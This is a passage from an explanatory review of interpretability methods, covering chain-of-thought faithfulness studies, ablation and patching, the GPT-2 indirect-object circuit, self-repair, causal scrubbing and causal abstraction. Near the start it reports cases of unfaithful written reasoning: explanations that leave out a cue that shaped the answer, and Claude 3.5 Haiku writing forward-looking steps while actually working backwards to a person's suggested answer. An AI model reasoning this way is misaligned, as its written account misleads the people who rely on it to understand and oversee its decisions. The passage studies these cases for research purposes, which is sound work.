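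These explanations omit a known cause of the answer, but that doesn't show how the model produced them. The model might have built a justification from the answer alone, or the expert's opinion might have influenced the explanation without being mentioned. To distinguish these possibilities, Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue inside the models and tested whether altering the cue there changed the explanation.

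The strongest result in the three main models came from a direction in activation space that predicted the cue accurately ($R^2 = 0.95$). Altering activations along this direction had a clear effect, larger than altering them along a random direction of similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the alterations differed in size, which may explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the cue is "not established", which is a weaker claim than saying the explanations ignore it.

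In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early the final answer is available in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a classifier to predict the final answer from the activations, interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer at once, and asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the classifier and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the written reasoning indicated a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods became more accurate as the reasoning went on. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the classifier and the outside reader improved, with a score near zero meaning that they improved together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on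 MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

Boppana and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning once the classifier was confident, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier test and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on easy questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer. Its steps may still be correct, because knowing the result beforehand doesn't make a derivation wrong. Reading the answer early with a classifier also doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

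*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the internal representations a model uses when it answers directly with those it uses when it answers after written reasoning, and treats reliance on the same representations as a sign that the reasoning is faithful. This standard suits questions that the model can answer with or without written reasoning. On harder questions, a difference might only mean that the reasoning helped produce the answer.

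In one case from the Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, outputs did distinguish between two accounts of written reasoning. The researchers gave the model a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. They told the model that a person had worked out the final answer as 4. The attribution graph indicated that the model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8, although its written steps ran forwards. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph indicated that the model had actually done the calculation.

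If that was right, changing the suggested answer should change the reasoning in the cosine problem but not the result in the square root problem. When the researchers varied the suggestion, the written steps in the cosine problem consistently arrived at the suggested answer. In the square root problem, the model always calculated the root correctly, despite some second-guessing.

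## Evidence from removing or replacing parts of the network

To find out which parts of a network produce its outputs, researchers change some parts while the network runs and measure the effect. For example, if an attention head helps GPT-2 small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", then removing the head's contribution should reduce the lead of "Mary" over "John". The result depends on what researchers replace that contribution with and on whether other parts of the network compensate.

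### What to put in place of an activation

Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so researchers who ablate a component have to choose another vector to add instead. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input.

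Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, can disrupt later layers more than mean ablation, which sets it to its average. As an invented example, suppose a head writes 10 along some direction when the right name comes first in the sentence and 12 when it comes second, and later layers depend on whether the value is above or below 11. Mean ablation sets the value to 11, which removes only the information about order. Zero ablation also removes the constant 11 and gives later layers a value that never occurs in normal use. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and used mean ablation for their circuit.

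Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". Every ordinary sentence in the task repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

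Resample ablation replaces an activation with one from another input, so the replacement is realistic but carries information about that input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example in which a model has to name a famous player's sport from three possible answers. Replacing all the activations with averages reduced accuracy to about 33%, the level expected from guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about a player of another sport reduced accuracy to zero, because those activations supported a wrong answer.

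### Necessity and sufficiency

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the network on a clean input, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and save its activations.
2. Do the same with a corrupted input, which is similar but lacks the information needed for the answer or has a different answer.
3. Run the network on one of the inputs again, replace chosen activations with those saved from the other, and measure the output.

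Noising means copying corrupted activations into the clean run. If performance falls, the network needed the original activations. Denoising means copying clean activations into the corrupted run. If performance recovers, those activations were enough to restore it.

To test a whole circuit, researchers can patch either the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues list the four combinations:

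| Input | Activations replaced | Expected result if the circuit is right | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit's, with corrupted ones | The network fails | Necessity |
| Clean | All others, with corrupted ones | The network still succeeds | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | The circuit's, with clean ones | The network starts to succeed | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | All others, with clean ones | The network still fails | Necessity |

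Corrupting all the connections outside the circuit in a clean run is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. When researchers restore the circuit, the clean information can also spread through connections outside it, which the stricter test prevents. A finding that a circuit is necessary or sufficient applies only to the inputs and replacement values that the researchers used.

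### Removing induction heads

To find out how much in-context learning depended on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, removing one attention head at a time at many points in training. They measured the loss on 10,000 texts after each ablation, and took in-context learning to be the difference between the loss at the 50th and the 500th token. In small models without MLPs, almost all of it seemed to come from induction heads, from the start of the sudden change in training until the end.

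| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | No ablations |
| They account for most of it | Strong evidence | Medium evidence | No ablations |

Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but they call the evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models because it would have taken too much computation. A larger model has more heads to remove and takes more computation to run, so the total grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 4/3. A model 1,000 times as large needs about 10,000 times the computation.

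The ablations test only part of the induction mechanism. In the reported results, Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but kept all later attention patterns from the normal run. A previous-token head contributes to induction by determining where the induction head attends, so removing it has no effect through this route if that attention pattern stays fixed. These ablations therefore show that the induction heads' output matters, but not that the heads depend on a previous-token head.

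Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning, but this measure can rise even when the model gets worse at prediction. Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 0.3 nats at the 50th token and by 0.1 at the 500th. The model is worse at both positions, but the difference between them, which is the measure of in-context learning, has grown by 0.2. Olsson and colleagues suggest that when removing a head damages ordinary prediction, copying from the context helps with more tokens than before. Since Şahin and colleagues found that this measure mostly reflects copying, the ablations are better evidence about copying than about learning a new task from examples.

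### Tracing the name circuit backwards

Ablating a head affects every later component that uses its output. To find out which components a head influences directly, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which changes the information that passes from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of a later head, or the final residual stream. The method has five steps:

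1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Prepare another run on the original sentence. Give the sender its output from the altered sentence, and fix every other head at its original output.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute.
4. Record what the receiver would compute.
5. Run the original sentence once more, set the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

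With the other heads fixed, the sender can influence the receiver only directly or through MLPs. If the logit difference between the two names falls, the connection matters for the task. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

They started from the output, where path patching identified the three name movers and the two negative name movers. Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Further steps back led to the heads that detect the repeated name, and then to the previous-token heads that some of those depend on. The full circuit has 26 heads:

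| Type of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
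| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

Path patching shows that these connections affect the answer. The roles in the last column also rest on other evidence, such as attention patterns and, for the name movers, a copying test on their weights.

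### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name when the output of every head outside $C$ is replaced by its mean.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone performs as well as the full model. It requires

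$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

to be small. The full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit 3.10, so the gap is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. Expressed as a percentage recovered, the score is

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100 = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \times 100 \approx 87\%.$$

The odds in favour of the right name are about 22 to 1 in the circuit and 35 to 1 in the full model.

Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If it does, removing any set of heads $K$ should affect the circuit and the full model in the same way, so

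$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$ inside $C$. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small differences. They then searched for bad cases by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, choosing each from a random sample to make the difference as large as possible. Some of the resulting sets gave differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of this test. The sets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not tell from them what was missing.

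Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing other heads first is necessary because a similar head might hide the effect. For example, with two of the three duplicate-token heads already removed, removing the third lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, which is 37% of the model's original value. For two backup heads the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1%. Wang and colleagues accept this as non-trivial, but it is weak evidence that the circuit needs those heads.

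The formula also counts changes in either direction, so a head can pass the test even when the circuit performs better without it. For example, after the researchers removed two of the name movers, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Wang and colleagues built one from 13 of the heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers, and it was about as faithful as the full circuit. But when they removed the same random sets or whole classes of heads from this circuit and the full model, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. Under the targeted search, however, both circuits differed from the model by similarly large amounts.

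### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues object that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choice of ablation as well as the circuit. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. They then varied the method for the indirect object circuit:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the 87% score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
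| Replace activations with resampled ones instead of means | Lower (clearly so only when ablating whole heads) |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit's stated positions | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the mean | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

A score over 100% means that the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, which doesn't make it a better result. The test may have removed something that normally limits the model's confidence. This score came from the test closest to the original hypothesis, since Wang and colleagues had specified which heads connect to which and at which positions.

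The difference in the last row comes from whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The percentage can be very large when the full model barely prefers either name, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

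The original paper also gives a different logit difference in its minimality test, 2.62 before the researchers remove any head from the circuit, which would make the faithfulness score 74%. The model's success on the task also depends on the measure and the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the model's accuracy as 79.7%, compared with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues report.

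One reply, which Miller and colleagues make themselves, is that the scores should differ because different ablations answer different questions. A researcher can use zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that the next word is a name, or mean ablation to take that for granted and study how the model chooses between names.

Miller and colleagues show how the choice of ablation can change the circuit, using a tiny transformer whose workings were already known because its weights had been compiled from a known program. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit under that method, but it can be left out under resample ablation, which preserves the information. An earlier study had concluded that three automatic methods of finding circuits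 missed parts of the correct one, but it had defined the correct circuit with zero ablation while the methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, and had all the methods ablate connections, each method found the circuit perfectly.

This reply resolves some of the disagreement. If a hypothesis specifies connections and positions, researchers should test those. But they often have no clear reason to prefer mean ablation to resampling. The 87% is therefore a result for one set of sentences and one procedure, and doesn't mean that researchers understand 87% of how the model does the task.

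### When other parts take over

Another difficulty is that the network may compensate for an ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the backup name movers took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Only four of the eight backups closely resembled the original name movers. One of the negative name movers also began contributing to the right answer.

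Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours networks that still work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

In one study, researchers removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. They measured both the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and its total effect, which is how much that logit changes when the layer is removed and later layers respond. Removing a layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses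 together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly added 2 to the logit would therefore seem to contribute only 0.6 when removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the rest of a network can also compensate in this way for the removal of a single head, and that this happens on ordinary text. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3. They measured this in several families of models, including on a million tokens in Pythia-1B, and found that the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and that the model sometimes did better without the head.

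Part of the repair doesn't involve any component taking over. Before calculating the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the network divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, the change in the logit from this cause alone is

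$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation reduced the divisor on every token where the head had a large direct effect, and resampling did so on 91% of them.

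Because of self-repair, a small drop after an ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues point out that the repair is usually incomplete, so ablations still provide some information. Researchers can also measure a component's direct effect. Path patching does this when the receiver is the final residual stream, because the other heads stay fixed and can't compensate. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way, although removing all three barely changes the answer. But the direct effect can also mislead, because a later MLP may cancel part of what a head writes.

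### Two heads that each suffice

Suppose attention heads A and B both detect a repeated name, and the network needs only one of them. Removing either head alone leaves the logit difference at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0 and destroys the behaviour. A researcher who tests one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

A circuit containing only A would also be perfectly faithful, with a score of $3/3$, or 100%, but it would fail the completeness test because it omits B. If $K$ contains A, the circuit without A has a logit difference of 0, while the full model without A still has a difference of 3 because of B. The gap between them is 3, the largest possible.

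Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They compare it with an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately. For two heads, the logit differences might be as follows:

| Gate | Both heads work | Only one works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| AND | 3 | 0 | 0 |
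| ADDER | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads working and disables one. This changes the result for the AND and ADDER gates, but not for the OR gate. Denoising starts with neither head working and restores one, which changes the result for the OR and ADDER gates, but not for the AND gate. Most automatic methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. In an OR gate, a method that removes heads one after another will discard whichever of A and B it tests first and then have to keep the other, so the circuit it reports depends on the order of testing.

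Chen and colleagues therefore use both noising and denoising. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising does, and an ADDER gate if both do. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including indirect object identification, and three methods for finding circuits. As predicted, removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, while removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. In the circuit for indirect object identification, the OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, and the AND gates usually combined heads with different functions.

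The combined method also produced more complete circuits. Chen and colleagues measured completeness by removing the whole circuit and seeing how badly the rest of the model did. When the circuits had the same number of connections, removing one found with both directions did more damage than removing one found by noising alone. Faithfulness was about the same for both, so a score based only on faithfulness would not have shown the improvement.

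Real components don't always fit one of the three gates. If one head could make up for 80% of the loss of another, the logit difference would be 3 with both heads intact, 2.4 with one intact and 0 with neither. Noising would show an effect of 0.6 and denoising an effect of 2.4, so the classification would depend on the threshold. Chen and colleagues deal with this by making both methods select the same number of connections, and warn that a mismatch in these numbers would put some ADDER connections in the wrong class.

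### Patching a single direction

Researchers sometimes want to test a feature, not a whole component. They can patch an activation along one direction and leave the rest of it unchanged. If $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ the activation from another input and $v$ a direction of length one, the patched activation is

$$a + \left((a' - a)\cdot v\right)v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching activations along a direction can change the output as though a feature had changed, even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. The patch may instead activate a dormant pathway, which could affect the output but plays no part in the normal computation.

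For example, a small invented network has an activation of three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and outputs $2x_2 + x_3$. Both $x_1$ and $x_3$ equal a feature that is either $-1$ or $1$, while $x_2$ is always zero. The network therefore passes on the feature only through $x_3$, because $x_2$ never changes and the output doesn't depend on $x_1$.

When the feature is $-1$, we have $a = (-1, 0, -1)$ and the output is $-1$. Patching along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input where the feature is 1, with $a' = (1, 0, 1)$, changes $a$ to $(0, 1, -1)$ and the output to 1, as if the feature had changed. But the patch leaves $x_3$ unchanged. It uses the information in $x_1$ to switch on $x_2$, which the network itself never does.

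In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, so a test for illusions may reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its method.

Makelov and colleagues ask what further evidence would show that a direction is the one the network uses, though they don't reject subspace patching. The invented example suggests two checks. Researchers can examine the weights to see whether later components read each part of the direction, and run ordinary inputs to see whether each part varies with the feature. If the reply is right, a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the explanation wrong. A successful patch still shows that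 researchers can control the output along that direction, even if the network doesn't normally use it.

### From relevant parts to what they compute

Interventions tie a behaviour to particular parts of a network, which matching outputs alone can't do. Ablation alone doesn't show what those parts compute, but researchers can learn this by choosing replacements that change one piece of information at a time.

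Wang and colleagues did this with the S-inhibition heads. These heads might tell the name movers which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (the second name in the sentence). In most sentences the two go together, so the researchers wrote sentences that separate them. Swapping the names in the first clause, for instance, changes the position of the repeated name but not the name itself. They then patched the S-inhibition heads with activations from these sentences and measured the logit difference:

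| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The S-inhibition heads carry information about both position and name, and position matters more. Reversing the position makes the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, while reversing the name only reduces the right name's lead. The position information seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads, because patching those heads with reversed positions reduced the lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did.

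The circuit can also be used to predict which inputs will make the unaltered model fail. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also observed the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their description of the circuit doesn't cover.

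Even with this evidence, "Interpretability in the Wild" could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads produce information about position. It proposes checking the duplicate-token heads' weights to see whether the QK matrix matches identical tokens and the OV matrix copies their positions.

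## Tests of a complete hypothesis

Intervening on a single head can show that it matters, but a proposed mechanism also specifies what information passes between heads. The proposal can pass many separate tests and still leave out something the network needs. Researchers can instead write down the entire mechanism and test all its parts together.

### Causal scrubbing

If a hypothesis about a network is right, some changes to the network's activations should make no difference. For instance, if a head only detects whether a sentence repeats a name, researchers should be able to replace its activation with one from any other sentence that repeats a name. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post, describes a procedure that makes all the replacements the hypothesis allows at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

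The researcher first writes the hypothesis $h$ in three parts:

- a graph $G$ of the network's actual computation, whose nodes might be attention heads
- a simpler graph $I$ of the quantities that the network supposedly computes
- a correspondence $c$ that links each node of $I$ to a node of $G$

Any node of $G$ without a partner in $I$ is unimportant according to the hypothesis.

A network might read three numbers and output whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C does not affect the output. When the input is (5, 6, 7), researchers can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They can replace C's activation with its activation on any input.

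The procedure applies this rule from the output backwards:

1. Choose a reference input at random.
2. Look at the components that feed into the output. For each important one, pick a random input that gives the same value of the matching quantity in $I$. For the unimportant ones, pick any input.
3. Treat each input picked for an important component as the new reference, and repeat step 2 for whatever feeds into that component, until nothing is left to replace.
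4. Compute the output from the resulting mixture of activations.

If $f(d)$ is the network's loss on example $d$, and $D$ is the dataset, a correct hypothesis should give

$$E_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D) \approx \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\left[f(d)\right].$$

The left side is the average loss after the replacements, and the right side is the normal average. Researchers usually report the result as a percentage of loss recovered,

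$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{normal}}},$$

where the baseline is the loss when the hypothesis explains nothing. The percentage can be negative or exceed 100. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft about the same method, describe it as an aid for comparing losses that means little as a fraction.

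The team first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They claimed that three heads supply the answer, with two checking that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checking that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They made two further claims about how the heads obtain this information. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss with one of these added, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements (here, up to 51 different inputs contributed to a single output), so it has more chances to fail.

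### The standard account of induction

Redwood Research then tested induction in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The account that Elhage and colleagues had derived from weights makes three claims about where an induction head gets its inputs:

- Its queries come straight from the current token's embedding.
- Its keys come from the previous-token head.
- Its values come straight from the embedding of the token it attends to.

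The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which repeating an earlier pair is often a good guess. They chose these tokens without looking at the rest of the text, so the set also includes texts in which induction gives the wrong answer. The model's normal loss on this set was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received activations from unrelated texts. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase.

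| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Every first-layer head contributes, with its attention pattern taken from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads behave as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
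| The previous-token head has some exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Each row adds to the one above. The first three columns each test one claim, and the last tests the claims together. The loss is about 0.194 under the standard account and about 0.166 under the final version.

The largest gains came from allowing more of the first layer to affect queries and keys. An induction head in this model compares both the current token and the tokens just before it with earlier text, so it can respond more strongly when two or three tokens in a row match.

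The fourth row corrects a problem in the earlier tests. Three first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. In the first layer, all the copies carry the same vector, so attending to all of them gives the same result as attending to the current token alone. But an attention pattern taken from another text points these heads at the wrong words, which had made the hypothesis look worse than it was.

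The last row covers punctuation and a few common words. In "I've", for example, the previous-token head partly skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The researchers used a short list of rules to classify tokens as typical or atypical, and acknowledged that the atypical tokens do not all behave alike.

The route that Elhage and colleagues found does exist, since the previous-token head alone recovers 79% of the effect of the keys. But their derivation studies only the token-matching term of the attention score and assumes the other terms are negligible. Positive eigenvalues in the matching term show that it does what the account requires, but not that the other terms are small. Causal scrubbing measures how much those terms matter on real text.

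Olah's correction to the composition scores concerned a different model, but it also counts against the idea that an induction head uses only one preceding token. The 35% figure may not have surprised specialists. Before revealing it, the Redwood team asked some of the researchers behind the in-context learning paper to guess it, and their guesses were roughly right.

### How to interpret the percentage

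A vague hypothesis can score better than a precise one. When the Redwood team left the previous-token head and the three self-attending heads untouched, they recovered 91%, more than with any hypothesis in the table. But that version specifies only that these heads matter, not what they do. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters would allow no replacements and recover 100%. The 89% is impressive only given how much the hypothesis specifies.

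It is also unclear what counts as a good score. In the comments on the post, one of the method's developers wrote that they had thought they understood such scores but had become confused about them. The developer suggested judging explanations by their usefulness, such as whether they help someone construct inputs that make the model fail.

A later review by a developer described the project's main contribution as negative results that led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months afterwards. The reviewer doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Others disagreed about what the low scores mean. One commenter worried that the method's standard for a circuit is too strict. Another had applied the method to published accounts of small networks that do modular arithmetic and found that they held up well. This suggests that some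 explanations pass the test, although these networks are much simpler than language models.

A high score can also be misleading, because causal scrubbing checks only whether a hypothesis sorts inputs into the right groups. Suppose that in every sentence of a dataset, the repeated name is also the subject of the second clause. A head that detects repetition and a head that detects the subject would then sort the sentences identically, so the test couldn't show which one the network has.

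Omissions can also cancel out. The negative name movers in the indirect object circuit lower the logit of the right name, so scrubbing them improves performance. If a hypothesis leaves out these heads, which improves the loss by 0.2, and also something useful, which worsens it by 0.2, it will recover 100% of the loss despite both omissions. Redwood Research proposes letting an opponent add to the hypothesis whatever details change the score most. Here, the opponent could add the negative heads and expose the other omission.

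### Causal abstraction

In causal scrubbing, researchers make replacements that should not change the network's performance. They can also make a change that should alter the output, and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. This second test is the idea behind causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

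An algorithm for indirect object identification might use one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name came second, so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary". In "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a book to", the repeated name came first. If researchers copy the variable's value from the Anna sentence into the Mary sentence, the algorithm should output the second name, "John".

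In the network, they patch the activations that supposedly hold this variable, and see whether the output is also "John". The proportion of swaps on which network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\left[\,N\!\left(b;\, z \leftarrow z(s)\right) = A\!\left(b;\, v \leftarrow v(s)\right)\right].$$

Here $b$ is the sentence that receives the value, $s$ is the sentence that supplies it, $v$ is the variable in the algorithm $A$, and $z$ is the matching part of the network. (The $N$ in front of the sum is the number of pairs, and the other is the network.)

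Researchers have to decide which part of the network to match with the variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that if they try the wrong matches, they may miss a causal structure that is present. The variable might also be spread over many neurons that each hold other information. To find it, researchers can train an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that turns the activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a new set of coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back:

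$$\mathbf{z} = \phi(\mathbf{h}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \phi^{-1}(\mathbf{z}').$$

In $\mathbf{z}'$, the coordinates assigned to the variable come from the other run and the rest stay as they were.

### Perfect matches in untrained networks

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map $\phi$ can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if $\phi$ can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that for every possible output, some activation produces it.

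Under these assumptions, a powerful map can carry out the algorithm itself. Because each activation identifies its input, the map can calculate the variable's value even if the network never does. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the remaining layers give whatever output the algorithm requires. The score then reflects what the map has learned and provides no information about the network.

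Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained nonlinear maps on untrained, randomly initialised language models and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. On an equality task, an earlier study with linear maps had found the first layer easier to match to the algorithm than later layers. With more powerful maps this difference disappeared, and randomly initialised networks scored over 80%.

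Requiring the map to be linear avoids the problem. A linear map can rotate or stretch the space of activations, but it can't work like a lookup table, so it finds a variable only if the network already represents that variable along some set of directions. The test then relies on networks representing information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always do so. If a linear map fails, the network might not run the algorithm, or it might store the variable in a form that the map can't find. Sutter and colleagues conclude that nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

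The complexity of the map may still be informative, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. Researchers can therefore use the same type of map on the trained network and an untrained copy, and compare the scores. If both score 100%, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. A much higher score for the trained network is better evidence, but Makelov and colleagues showed that even a linear swap can work through a dormant pathway.

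### Published circuits against random ones

Faithfulness scores, such as the 87% for the indirect object circuit, mean little until researchers know what an arbitrary set of components would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria for a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier work.

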